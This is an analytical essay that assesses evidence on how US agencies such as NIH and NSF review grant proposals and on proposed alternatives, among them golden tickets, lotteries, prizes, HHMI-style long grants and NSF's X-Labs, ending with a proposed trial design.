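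This is a stronger argument against the remedy than against the diagnosis. It makes it hard to blame the slowdown on government grants alone, but it doesn't prove that business research is less productive. Companies might have achieved even less without the extra spending, or poorer public science might have held them back. Donovan adds that the early-stage research that companies do fund is mostly in areas that fit their business, such as AI and quantum computing.

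Kratsios blames a calcified system, but in the same sentence he says that federally funded science brings taxpayers a high return, citing the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens. They studied what happened to productivity after postwar changes in agencies' research budgets that had little to do with the state of the economy. According to Ritter, they estimate annual returns of 140 to 210%. The Congressional Budget Office is much more cautious, estimating that each dollar the government spends on research outside defense adds about $2 to $5 to the economy over thirty years, in today's value.

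Research can yield high returns even as its productivity falls, because the economy has grown. An idea that raises output by 0.1% is worth $3 billion a year in a $3 trillion economy and $30 billion in a $30 trillion one. If such ideas now cost ten times as much to find, the return on each dollar is unchanged. The estimates of high returns make deep cuts look costly, but they average over everything the agencies funded, so they can't show whether someone other than a panel would have picked better projects.

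## How well review panels choose research

A panel is worth running only if its scores depend more on the proposals than on who reads them, and if the projects it scores well turn out better than the rest. Kratsios thinks that panels can recognize good science but struggle to pick out exceptional work, and that they favor the least divisive ideas. Most of the evidence on panels comes from NIH.

### Whether reviewers agree

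The best-known test found no measurable agreement among reviewers. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied NIH's process and had 43 scientists score 25 real applications. They measured agreement as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. This share would be 1 if everyone who read an application gave it the same score, and 0 if one reviewer's score didn't help predict another's. They estimated it at 0, with a margin of error reaching up to 0.14.

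According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, individual reviewers gave worse scores when they listed more weaknesses. But they differed in how heavily they counted a weakness, so two people could each find five faults in the same proposal and one would give it a 2 and the other a 5.

However, NIH had funded all 25 applications, so Pier's team was looking for agreement among proposals that were all good. In *When zero may not be zero* (2021), Erosheva, Martinková and Lee examined 2,076 NIH applications that ranged from the best to the worst, and found agreement of 0.34. When they left out the worst-scoring third, agreement fell to zero. They chose which applications to leave out by the same scores whose agreement they were measuring, which exaggerates the drop, but they are right to warn that reviewers who show no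 agreement on good proposals may still agree across the full range.

Averaging several reviews gives a more reliable score, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If single reviewers agree at a level *r*, the reliability of an average of *n* reviews is:

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For three NIH reviewers, that is (3 × 0.34) / (1 + 2 × 0.34) = 0.61, which Erosheva and colleagues consider good.

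*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) reported a much lower figure. In the study, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, including 24 early versions that NIH had turned down, and about 26 people read each one. With three reviewers, reliability was only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because NIH eventually funded a version of all 48 proposals. The reviewers agreed most about the quality of the scientist and much less about the significance of the project. Forscher's team suspects that reviewers judged scientists by counting publications and past grants, which is easy to agree on but doesn't necessarily identify a good project.

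NIH's panels also discuss the stronger applications before they vote. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports on mock panels that scored the same applications. On another scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.08 among individual reviewers and 0.67 within panels after discussion, but slightly below zero between panels. Discussion had led the members of each panel to a shared view that differed from those of other panels.

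Some disagreement among reviewers is useful. *Registered report protocol*, a plan for a study of Norwegian reviewers, points out that funders want reviewers with different expertise. A statistician may mark a proposal down for its small sample while a biologist praises the question, and both may be right. Differences in expertise can explain why two reviewers disagree, but not why two panels with a similar mix of skills would.

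### Whether scores predict results

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. A grant with a score one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, even after they accounted for the scientist's publications, past grants and university, so the reviewers had noticed something that wasn't on the applicant's résumé. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* reports that for each ten points worse a grant scored, it was 19% less likely to produce a high-impact paper and 14% less likely to produce a patent. Another study of the same NIH data reached a conclusion that sounds opposite.

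*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If NIH had funded only the half with the best percentiles, it would have funded 58% of the more-cited half, compared with 50% if it had chosen at random. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

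Both results can be right, because a score can be useful on average and nearly useless for a single grant. In Fang's data, citations fall by about 10 with each percentile point, so a grant at the 5th percentile would collect about 100 more on average than one at the 15th, a large difference when the typical grant gets 128. But the standard deviation among grants with similar scores is about 600 citations, about six times that difference. An agency that funds thousands of grants benefits from the average difference, but an individual applicant's result depends mostly on luck.

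Even the average difference may be partly spurious, because scientists cite more papers than they used to and NIH has become more selective, so newer grants tend to have both better percentiles and more citations. But grants at the 2nd percentile or better got clearly more citations than the rest. Panels may therefore recognize a few exceptional proposals, which is slightly more than Kratsios credits them with. They do badly between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, where NIH makes most of its close decisions.

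Fang's team also cites two smaller studies by people who disagree about what to do next. Neither study found a link between scores and productivity. Jeremy Berg, who opposes Kratsios's proposal, wrote one about the NIH institute he used to run, and Michael Lauer, who wants fundamental reform, co-wrote the other.

None of these studies can show whether panels rejected the wrong projects, because a rejected project produces no grant-funded papers to count. Projects funded despite poor scores are not a fair substitute for rejected ones, since NIH staff chose them as exceptions, presumably because they saw something the panel had missed, and often gave them smaller budgets.

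Studying only the winners also makes scores look less informative than they are. If scores explained 25% of the differences in merit among all applicants, the same scores would explain only about 7% among the top-scoring fifth. Fang's 1% is still well below that, but some of the gap may arise because citations are a poor measure of merit. Agencies would learn more by following applicants who narrowly missed funding, as Kratsios and Vought ask in their memorandum.

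### How many of the best projects win

Even a panel that scores projects fairly well will miss most of the best ones when money is short. Suppose 1,000 scientists apply for 100 awards, and the correlation between the panel's scores and the projects' true merit is 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. If scores and merit both follow a bell curve, the panel funds about 32 of the best 100 projects, compared with about 10 if it chose at random.

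| Correlation between score and merit | Best 100 projects funded, with 100 awards | Best 100 projects funded, with 200 awards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 10 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 51 |
| 0.7 | 47 | 69 |
| 1 (perfect ranking) | 100 | 100 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 gets 15 more of the best projects funded, and doubling the number of awards gets 19 more funded. Better scoring would cost less than doubling the awards, but no one knows how to achieve it. The table also supports Kratsios's point that noisy scores do more harm when money is scarce.

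Nobody can observe true merit, so its correlation with reviewers' scores is unknown, but it can't be higher than the square root of the scores' reliability. That maximum is 0.78 with Erosheva's reliability of 0.61, and 0.45 with Forscher's 0.2. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore plausible, though it could be lower if reviewers' agreement reflects something other than merit.

Panels do much better at keeping out weak work. In the same example, only about 16 of the 100 awards go to projects from the weaker half of the pool, compared with 50 under random choice. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar contrast among real reviewers, with pairs agreeing 81 to 82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding but only 33 to 35% of the time on the top ones. Part of that gap is probably due to chance, since even careless reviewers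 will often agree on whichever verdict is more common.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* covers 50,727 proposals to the European Union's Marie Curie program, which funds training and exchanges for researchers. All three reviewers' scores were within ten points of one another for 25% of the proposals, and those proposals had the highest average scores. But the scale stops at 100, which leaves reviewers less room to disagree about a proposal near the top.

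### Whether panels penalize novelty

Kevin Boudreau, an economist at Northeastern University, has surveyed the randomized experiments on peer review. In 2016, he and three colleagues published one of the clearest tests of how reviewers treat new ideas. They organized a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to 142 scientists, who scored 15 each without knowing who had written them. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of keywords had never appeared together in earlier research.

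Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own specialty. The second finding is the opposite of what one would expect if reviewers mainly favored their own fields.

The experiment doesn't show that the low scores were mistakes. Novel projects probably do fail more often, but whether that should count against them depends on what the funder wants. If one project is certain to produce a result worth 1 and another has a 10% chance of a result worth 20, the risky project is worth twice as much on average (0.1 × 20 = 2). A panel that asks which project is more likely to work will still choose the safe one.

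Later studies of funders found similar caution, with some exceptions. The European Union created the European Research Council to fund ambitious and risky research. In 2022, Reinhilde Veugelers, Paula Stephan and Jian Wang reported that applicants to the council with a history of unusually novel work were less likely to win grants, especially early in their careers.

NIH's record is more mixed. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya, whom Trump later chose to run the agency, found in 2020 that NIH supported papers built on fairly new ideas more often than papers built on old ones. But NIH was slow to back the newest ideas, and had become slower over the decades. They studied published papers, not applications, so they couldn't tell whether panels had rejected the newest ideas or scientists had never proposed them.

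*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) examines another explanation for caution at NIH and NSF, the averaging of reviewers' scores, which Kratsios also blames. If averaging is the cause, an agency could keep the same reviewers and give them golden tickets. If the reviewers themselves give novel proposals lower scores, averaging the scores of more reviewers will only produce a more precise estimate of that penalty.

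### What review costs

Applicants do most of the work in a grant competition. Danielle Herbert and colleagues surveyed Australian medical researchers in 2013 and found that a new proposal took about 38 working days to write. At that rate, the 1,000 proposals in the example would take 38,000 working days, or 380 for each of the 100 awards, which is more than a year and a half of one scientist's working time. Some of this time is useful, because writing a proposal forces scientists to plan, and they can often reuse the text. But changing who reads the proposals would save very little of it unless agencies also asked for shorter proposals.

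Delay is easier to attribute to review itself, because agencies have to find willing experts, wait for their reports and assemble a panel. Britain has measured how much time can be saved by "distributed peer review", in which everyone who applies must also review other applications to the same competition. Under the government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, updated in June 2026, each applicant reviews up to five other applications within three or four weeks.

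UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, tried this in a competition for early-career fellowships on how AI is changing science. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that the process was 53 to 65% faster than usual and saved about three months, which implies that it took about two months instead of about five. Of the applicants who answered a survey, 88% said that reviewing had improved their own grant writing.

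Applicants who review one another have a reason to mark down their rivals. This incentive is probably weak in a large competition, where marking down five rivals out of several hundred barely changes a reviewer's own chances, but it could matter in a small one.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a large private funder in Germany, compared the two systems more directly. The University of Sheffield's *How to speed up peer review* describes a trial in which all 140 proposals went through both a conventional panel and distributed review. The panel recommended 11 and the applicants recommended 10. Because the foundation funded both sets, researchers can eventually do what most funders cannot and compare what the two groups of winners achieve.

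Since October 2026, UKRI has been expanding its use of distributed review in competitions that attract many applications, as part of a plan to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. It is also testing whether its own staff can reject the weakest applications before anyone else reads them. The Research on Research Institute (2026) is running a safer test, in which staff at several funders predict which proposals will fail but their predictions don't affect the decisions. If the staff are usually right, expert reviewers could spend their time on the close cases.

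### How panels could improve

The British trial also produced the clearest recent evidence that extra reviewers help. The consistency of scores rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. If consistent scores also tracked merit, this increase would raise the number of the best 100 projects that win funding from about 41 to 60. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the reviewers share no bias.

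Having nine reviewers instead of three for each of 1,000 proposals means 9,000 reviews instead of 3,000, and nine willing people are very hard to find, according to Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age*. Distributed review makes this easier, since every new application brings at least one new reviewer. The Volkswagen Foundation got about ten reviews per proposal because many proposals had several applicants. If every applicant applied alone and reviewed five other proposals, each proposal would get only five reviews, which gives a consistency of about 0.53 by the formula above.

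A cheaper idea is to make scoring clearer. The reviewers in Pier's study disagreed partly about how many points to deduct for a weakness, so an agency could define its scale more precisely or adjust the scores of reviewers who are always harsh. The evidence so far is discouraging. In the Norwegian trial described in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, reviewers who learned how their scores compared with their colleagues' agreed no more closely on scores than reviewers who received only general information.

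Choosing different reviewers, such as more experienced ones, may not reduce disagreement much either. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. They examined factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and found that most had only small effects on disagreement.

Panels also spread influence over funding among many people, an advantage separate from accuracy. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, 2025) includes making decisions more democratic among the purposes of peer review. The European Union's Horizon 2020 program used more than 20,000 expert reviewers, and it would be hard for any faction or official to control them all. Kratsios's complaint that scientists who receive grants also award them is fair, but giving their decisions to a small group of program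 officers would concentrate that power further. Someone who values spreading influence could reasonably prefer panels even if another method chose slightly better projects.

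## Whether the proposed alternatives choose better

Review panels probably miss most of the best projects when money is short, so another method could plausibly do better. Showing that one does requires comparing its results with what a panel would have achieved with the same money. Researchers have come closest to making this comparison for long grants to outstanding scientists, and a few useful studies cover prizes and the Energy Department's ARPA-E. For most of the other methods, Kratsios relies on lists of successes.

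### Long grants to individual scientists

Kratsios's main evidence comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity that funds biomedical scientists. HHMI gives each investigator about $10 million over seven years, with few reporting requirements and freedom to change projects.

Scientists on ordinary NIH grants sometimes take that freedom anyway. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail, and NIH urged him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

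In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso examined whether HHMI's terms encourage more gambles like Capecchi's. They followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 and compared them with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on NIH and other funders.

HHMI did not pick its investigators at random, so Azoulay and his colleagues adjusted the comparison. They estimated each scientist's chance of appointment, *p*, from publications, NIH funding, career age and similar facts, then weighted each prize winner by *p* / (1 − *p*). A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment gets a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.11, so the prize winners HHMI was most likely to appoint count most. In their preferred estimates, they compared how much each group's output changed after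 the appointments.

HHMI's investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 97% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also moved into newer topics and published 35% more "flops", papers with a lower citation rank than anything they had written before.

Kratsios treats the combination of more hits and more misses as the signature of genuine exploration. The hits support him better than the misses do, because people who publish 39% more papers will usually publish more bad ones too. Suppose a comparison scientist wrote 100 papers, including 5 hits and 10 flops. The estimates imply about 139 papers for an HHMI investigator, with 10 hits and 13 or 14 flops. The share of hits rises from 5% to 7%, but the share of flops stays at about 10%. (This is rough, since the estimate for flops comes from a simpler method.)

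A bigger problem is that HHMI chose these scientists because it expected great things of them. Weighting can adjust for differences in publication and funding records, but a committee that studies candidates closely may notice promise that doesn't appear in those records. Nintil points out that the HHMI group already had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers per person as the comparison group before appointment. By the end of their careers, the unadjusted ratio was 2.65, only 16% higher. This increase understates any effect of the appointment because career totals include the earlier papers.

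HHMI's investigators also had more money, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH's grantees. For $10 million, NIH could pay for eight five-year grants at $250,000 a year, and nobody has shown that one HHMI investigator makes more breakthroughs than eight ordinary grantees. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, a study of Canadian university researchers, two small grants produced 20% more high-impact articles than one large grant. But most of those researchers were not the rare people HHMI looks for.

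Prestige seems to explain little of the result. Azoulay and two other colleagues examined papers that scientists had published before HHMI appointed them, since the appointment could not have improved those papers. Citations to the papers rose only slightly and briefly after the appointment.

 HHMI's investigators got more money, more time, freedom to change direction and detailed criticism from eminent scientists, and the study cannot separate these.

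The two groups' output stayed similar for about three years after the appointments and diverged only after four or five. A review of HHMI investigators' publications in year three would therefore have shown no benefit, and the periodic reviews that Kratsios and Vought want could also come too soon. HHMI allowed for such delays. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second, and a scientist's recent achievements clearly affected only the second decision.

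HHMI also relied on universities to nominate candidates, who kept their university posts. Azoulay and his colleagues warn that they cannot say how easily, or at what cost, the program could grow, because it accepts only exceptionally promising scientists.

NIH's Pioneer Award is a smaller federal version. According to Nintil, it goes to around 11 scientists a year and pays each about $700,000 a year for five years. Applicants submit a broad research plan instead of a detailed project. Kratsios says its results are comparable to HHMI's. His source is a 2014 article by Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, and colleagues, so the claim comes from the agency that runs the award. The winners are also few and highly selected, which makes a fair comparison group hard to find.

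Kratsios writes of NSF's graduate fellowships that "the results speak for themselves", because more than forty former fellows have won Nobel Prizes. NSF has awarded over 70,000 of these fellowships since 1952, so roughly one fellow in 1,750 has won one. That is a high rate, but NSF picks some of the country's best students, and many of them would have done well without its money. The same objection applies to the 29 Nobel Prizes that *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* credits to HHMI's program.

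A better test compares fellows with applicants who narrowly lost. Gretchen Chapman and Clark McCauley did this in 1993, using applicants NSF's reviewers had rated about equally. The winners were somewhat more likely to finish their doctorates, but the fellowship made little difference to their early-career success. The study can't show whether making a fellowship portable gets students into better laboratories, the benefit Kratsios cares about most.

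### Golden tickets

Denmark's Villum Foundation has used golden tickets since 2017 in a program called the Villum Experiment, which funds unusual ideas in science and engineering. Reviewers read proposals without knowing who wrote them, and each reviewer has one ticket.

Kratsios says the ticket system saves risky breakthroughs, helps less prominent researchers and attracts better reviewers. For these claims he cites a news article in *Nature* and a think-tank proposal, not a comparison between rescued projects and others. The Danish program combines tickets with anonymous proposals, so if young scientists do well in it, the anonymity could be the reason. The memorandum asks agencies to try only the tickets.

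A ticket replaces the average of several reviewers' opinions with one reviewer's enthusiasm, which is less reliable. Given the level of agreement that Erosheva and colleagues found among NIH reviewers, the correlation with a project's merit can be at most 0.58 for one reviewer's score and 0.78 for the average of three. Tickets would therefore help only if strong enthusiasm carries information that an ordinary score does not, for instance because the enthusiast is the only reviewer who understands the method.

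The most relevant evidence is discouraging. In 2018 Adrian Barnett and two colleagues examined 227 funded applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed. Projects with better average scores later received more citations, but projects that had divided the reviewers did no better than others. Because the study included only funded projects, it probably missed the most divisive proposals, which are the ones a ticket would fund.

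NSF's technology directorate was planning a golden-ticket pilot by early 2023, and Kratsios says it has begun. In September 2026, Brian Stone, who is running NSF in the absence of a director, promised further experiments with the tickets, but he described them without reporting any results from the pilot (Stone, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). He also called NSF's existing merit review "the gold standard" for grants.

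### Fast grants

Fast Grants, the private program that Kratsios admires, began in April 2020 to fund research on Covid-19. A small group of biologists read the applications. Kratsios praises the program's 48-hour decisions. The organizers originally promised that speed, but later rounds took up to two weeks. The program made more than 260 grants from a fund of about $50 million.

Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, who ran Fast Grants, published their own account of what they learned, based mainly on a survey of recipients. Of those who replied, 64% said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months.

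These answers are good evidence that quick money was useful when laboratories were closing and normal funders were slow, but weak evidence for Kratsios's claim that the speed involved no "significant sacrifice to scientific quality". The survey covered only grateful recipients' opinions of their own projects, not the views of rejected applicants, and nobody sent the same applications to a conventional panel to compare its choices. Many recipients also worked at leading universities, so the reviewers could rely on applicants' reputations. That would work less well for the unknown young scientists Kratsios wants to help.

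A better precedent for a federal agency is NSF's own program of small exploratory grants, which program officers could make without outside review. From 1990 to 2006 they made nearly 5,000, worth $284 million in total. In a 2013 evaluation based on citations, interviews and a survey, Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander concluded that the program had been highly successful at producing transformative results. They also found that program officers routinely used it less than the rules allowed.

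NSF replaced that program with two others, EAGER for risky exploratory work and RAPID for urgent work. Stone says NSF is expanding such grants, with applications of a few pages. The record suggests that officers' reluctance to use their freedom may limit fast grants more than a lack of legal power does. To address this, an agency could reserve money that officers can spend only on fast grants.

### Partial lotteries

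In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, and the funder picks at random from the rest or from those near the cut-off. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and the British Academy and the Swiss National Science Foundation have also used lotteries. Neither Kratsios's report nor the memorandum recommends lotteries, although Kratsios praises Britain's Metascience Unit for its work on "partial randomization of awards".

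A lottery does not choose better projects on average than a review panel if the panel's scores contain any useful information. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals for 100 awards, a panel whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with merit funds about 32 of the best 100 projects. The 200 proposals it scores highest include about 51 of the best 100, so drawing the 100 awards at random from those 200 would fund only 25 or 26 of them.

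The loss is much smaller if the funder draws lots only where scores barely differ. Reviewers can then stop arguing over differences they can't reliably detect, and prejudice can't affect the final draw. A lottery might also save applicants' time, but the evidence for that is poor. In a survey of applicants for the New Zealand grants, 63% found random selection acceptable, but most said it had not changed how they prepared their applications.

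The most valuable benefit of a lottery may be that it lets a funder measure what its money achieved. Winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance, so the funder can follow both and compare them. Azoulay and his colleagues had to construct a comparison group for HHMI's investigators statistically. If HHMI had made its final choices by lot from a list of equally good finalists, the losers would have been that group.

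### Prizes

A sponsor that pays only for results does not have to judge proposals. DARPA offered $1 million in 2004 for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. The best entry traveled a little over seven miles, and DARPA did not award the prize. In 2005 it doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished a similar course.

The best evidence that prizes encourage invention comes from a study by Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas of the farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England ran from 1839 to 1939. The society often rotated its prizes among types of machine on a fixed schedule, so it was not simply choosing fields where progress was already fast. The prizes attracted many more entrants and improved the quality of patents at the time, and medals had a larger effect than cash.

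That finding is in tension with the memorandum's target of $3 of private money for each federal dollar. Private spending is easy to count, but it is a cost of the competition rather than a result. The $10 million prize for a private spacecraft, which Kratsios cites, drew a lot of money from many teams that were mostly solving the same problem. Paul Allen alone spent around $25 million backing the winners. Duplication can be worthwhile if nobody knows which design will work, but an agency that aims for the ratio could reward wasteful spending.

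Prizes also favor people who can pay their own costs until they win, so prizes open competition to outsiders mainly when those costs are low. Three students of computing and robotics won a prize for reading a Roman scroll too fragile to unroll, and they mostly needed computers and time. A biologist who must keep a colony of mice for three years needs money before starting the work.

### Program managers and regranting

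DARPA's program managers pick the problems and the teams, and they can stop a project that falls behind. Outside experts may advise them, but the managers do not have to follow the experts' scores. Kratsios credits this model with GPS, the internet and stealth aircraft. These examples show that the model can work, but not how often it fails or how other agencies would have done with the same budget. Unlike NIH, DARPA serves a department that buys the technology it develops.

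ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version, has kept better records. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney compared the projects its managers chose with those that would have been chosen by reviewers' scores alone. The managers favored proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of them. In effect, they were already using something like golden tickets. This confirms that managers choose differently from panels, but not that they choose better.

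In 2020, Goldstein and three other colleagues compared 25 young companies that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and with similar energy companies. The funded companies patented more than every comparison group. They did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not clearly better than the other companies. The sample is small, and ARPA-E presumably rejected some applicants because they were weaker, but this is still among the best evidence on any ARPA agency.

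Azoulay, Goldstein, Kearney and Erica Fuchs argue that the model suits young technologies with plenty of room to improve, in fields where existing institutions work poorly. It is much less suited to research with no defined goal. It also depends on good managers with real independence, since their discretion would let a bad or politically directed manager do more damage.

Regranting spreads funding decisions among many people. A funder might give 1,000 scientists $50,000 each to award to a promising person or project. Kratsios's ban on awards within a scientist's own institution would not stop two friends at different universities from funding each other. An agency could catch direct swaps by comparing lists of awards, but it would struggle to catch favors traded among four or five people.

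Kratsios cites no evaluation of regranting. Working scientists plausibly hear of good projects early, but they hear most about projects in their own circles. Regranting may therefore find unknown people only if the regranters come from outside the usual places.

### Focused research organizations and X-Labs

Kratsios recommends focused research organizations (FROs), which are temporary nonprofits. They employ full-time engineers and scientists to do work that is not profitable enough for a company, and they release tools or data that others can use.

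*Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (Correa, 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists three early results from this model: the largest map yet of how drugs interact with their targets, a global atlas for a method of removing carbon dioxide with seawater, and a 27-fold cut in the cost of measuring proteins. These are the kinds of product the model promises, and other scientists can check and use them. But the federation published the original FRO proposal in 2020, so it is not a neutral judge. A list of finished products also leaves out organizations that failed, and it can't show what university laboratories would have done with the same money.

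NSF's X-Labs, first described in December 2025 as Tech Labs, are the federal test of the idea. In May 2026, NSF announced $1.5 billion for them over ten years. Caleb Watney's original proposal was larger. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he wanted 25 labs, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, for a total of $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion.

An X-Lab goes through three main stages:

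| Stage | Length | Money for each team | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | 9 to 12 months | Up to $1.5 million in total | Plans its mission, budget, milestones and legal structure |
| Phase 1 | 2 to 3 years | Up to $50 million a year | Hires full-time staff and builds the technology |
| Phase 2 | Varies | Not fixed in advance | Refines the technology or spins it off |

NSF decides before each new phase which teams can continue. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* gives $10 million a year as the low end of the Phase 1 range and notes that NSF had not specified how many teams it would fund. If NSF spent the full $1.5 billion on three years of Phase 1, it could fund ten teams at $50 million a year each or 50 teams at $10 million, with nothing left for Phase 2.

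Unusually, NSF requires teams to be largely independent by Phase 1, though a university can host them during Phase 0. A parent institution must not control the team's spending, hiring or research direction, or own its inventions. The team should be able to make decisions "in days not weeks", and its leaders must normally work for it full time.

NSF pays for each milestone only after the team has reached it and NSF has accepted the evidence, although a team can ask to renegotiate. This is almost the opposite of HHMI's approach, which tolerates early failure. Milestones make sense for building a microscope, because everyone can agree on what it should do, but they would work much less well in a search for an unknown cause of disease. Because NSF pays afterward, a new nonprofit also needs savings or donors to cover its first salaries.

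Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs and previously worked at several ARPA agencies, told Ruiz that he wanted to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects". He expects Phase 0 to produce some technical progress as well as plans, enough to take NSF "from disbelief to doubt".

NSF (2026) announced the first seven teams on 7 December, all working on scientific instruments for sensing and imaging. Theia Labs, part of Adam Marblestone's nonprofit Convergent Research, plans to map proteins and sugars inside tissue, one molecule at a time. Another team, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants to build microscopes that read the molecular state of cells directly from light. The Phase 0 rules allow a university to lead a team, although the program is for research "outside of traditional institutions."

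NSF picked seven teams, more than it first planned. In January, the American Physical Society's APS News (2026) reported that NSF would pick two to four teams per topic and then keep one or two. The seven teams can receive at most $10.5 million in total in Phase 0, under 1% of the program's budget. The other four topics are quantum systems, which opened in May, and three that NSF (2026) added in September: AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics".

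It is too early for results from X-Labs, but the program already has critics. Correa cites an essay in *Science* in which Azoulay doubts that government money is the right way to expand independent labs. Physics World reports a fear that NSF could pay for X-Labs by cutting its existing directorates by as much as 30%. Correa replies that the money comes from the technology directorate's own budget and amounts to about 2% of NSF's research spending. If that figure is right, X-Labs alone could not explain 30% cuts across the agency.

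Evaluation will be difficult because NSF is choosing the teams it thinks are best. It could still learn a good deal by following the strongest rejected teams, some of which will find other funding. By the end of Phase 1, NSF should know whether the winners built what they promised, but it will take longer to learn whether other scientists find the tools useful.

### Where each method fits

The table rates the evidence that each method chooses or produces better research than ordinary panel review. Speed and popularity do not affect the ratings.

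| Method | Strength of evidence | Research it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Long grants to people | Moderate: Azoulay and colleagues found many more hits, but HHMI's investigators had more money and exceptional promise | Open-ended work by scientists with a strong record |
| Graduate fellowships | Weak to moderate: winners finished more doctorates than similar losers, with little later difference | Training, and students who may need to change laboratory |
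| Golden tickets | Weak: no comparison of results, and divisive projects did no better in one small study | Unusual ideas that only some reviewers can judge |
| Fast grants | Weak to moderate: a favorable evaluation at NSF, and a survey of recipients elsewhere | Urgent work and cheap first tests |
| Partial lotteries | Weak for better choices, strong in principle as a way to measure a grant's effect | Close calls among proposals of similar quality |
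| Prizes | Moderate: the English farm prizes raised entry and patent quality | Clear goals with many possible routes and low starting costs |
| Regranting | Very weak: Kratsios cites no evaluation | Small, early grants to people outside a funder's view |
| ARPA program managers | Moderate for patents at ARPA-E, weak for basic science | Young technologies with a definable goal |
| FROs and X-Labs | Weak: promising products, but no comparison group | Tools, datasets and other mid-sized engineering work |

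### How to test golden tickets

Kratsios proposes a trial in which NIH would randomly assign golden tickets to some study sections, then track the novelty and citations of projects from sections with and without them. Randomizing is the right idea because it would prevent NIH from giving the tickets to its most adventurous sections. In its simplest form, though, the trial would probably be too small to detect a benefit.

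Suppose NIH gives tickets to 20 panels and withholds them from 20 others. Each panel's reviews lead to 25 grants a year, and in the first group three of the 25 come from tickets. Suppose also that 5% of ordinary grants produce a major discovery, and that tickets double this to 10%. The overall rate in the ticket group would still rise only to 5.6%, because 22 of every 25 grants are ordinary.

The number of grants needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual standard of significance, is about:

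n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. If they are 5% and 5.6%, the trial would need nearly 22,000 grants per group. Twenty panels produce 500 a year, so that would require about 44 years of awards.

NIH could get an answer much sooner by comparing each ticketed project with the project it would displace:

1. At each of a panel's three meetings a year, NIH gives a ticket to one reviewer, whom it picks by lot. The reviewer can use it only on a sound proposal that would otherwise miss out, and not for a collaborator or a colleague.
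2. NIH pairs that proposal with the lowest-ranked one it would normally fund from the same panel.
3. A computer picks one of the two at random, and NIH funds it on the same terms it would have given the other.
4. NIH follows both scientists, including the one who lost.

The comparison is now between 5% and 10%, which requires about 430 funded projects in each group. If 150 panels took part, they would produce 450 pairs a year and fund about 225 projects of each type, so two years of awards would be enough. With 40 panels, it would take about seven years. At $1.25 million each, the 860 grants would cost nearly $1.1 billion, but NIH would have spent that money on one proposal or the other anyway.

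Novelty would be a poor main measure of the trial's results. Reviewers are supposed to use tickets on novel proposals, so a rise in novelty would show only that they had followed the instructions. NIH should decide before the trial what counts as a major discovery. It could combine citations with the judgment of experts who don't know which projects had tickets.

Pairing would not show whether scientists submit bolder proposals once they know tickets exist. To find out, NIH would also need some panels without tickets, as Kratsios proposes, and would have to tell applicants which panels had them. NSF describes its new Office of Metascience as a testbed for studying how scientists respond to new review methods, so it could run a similar trial.

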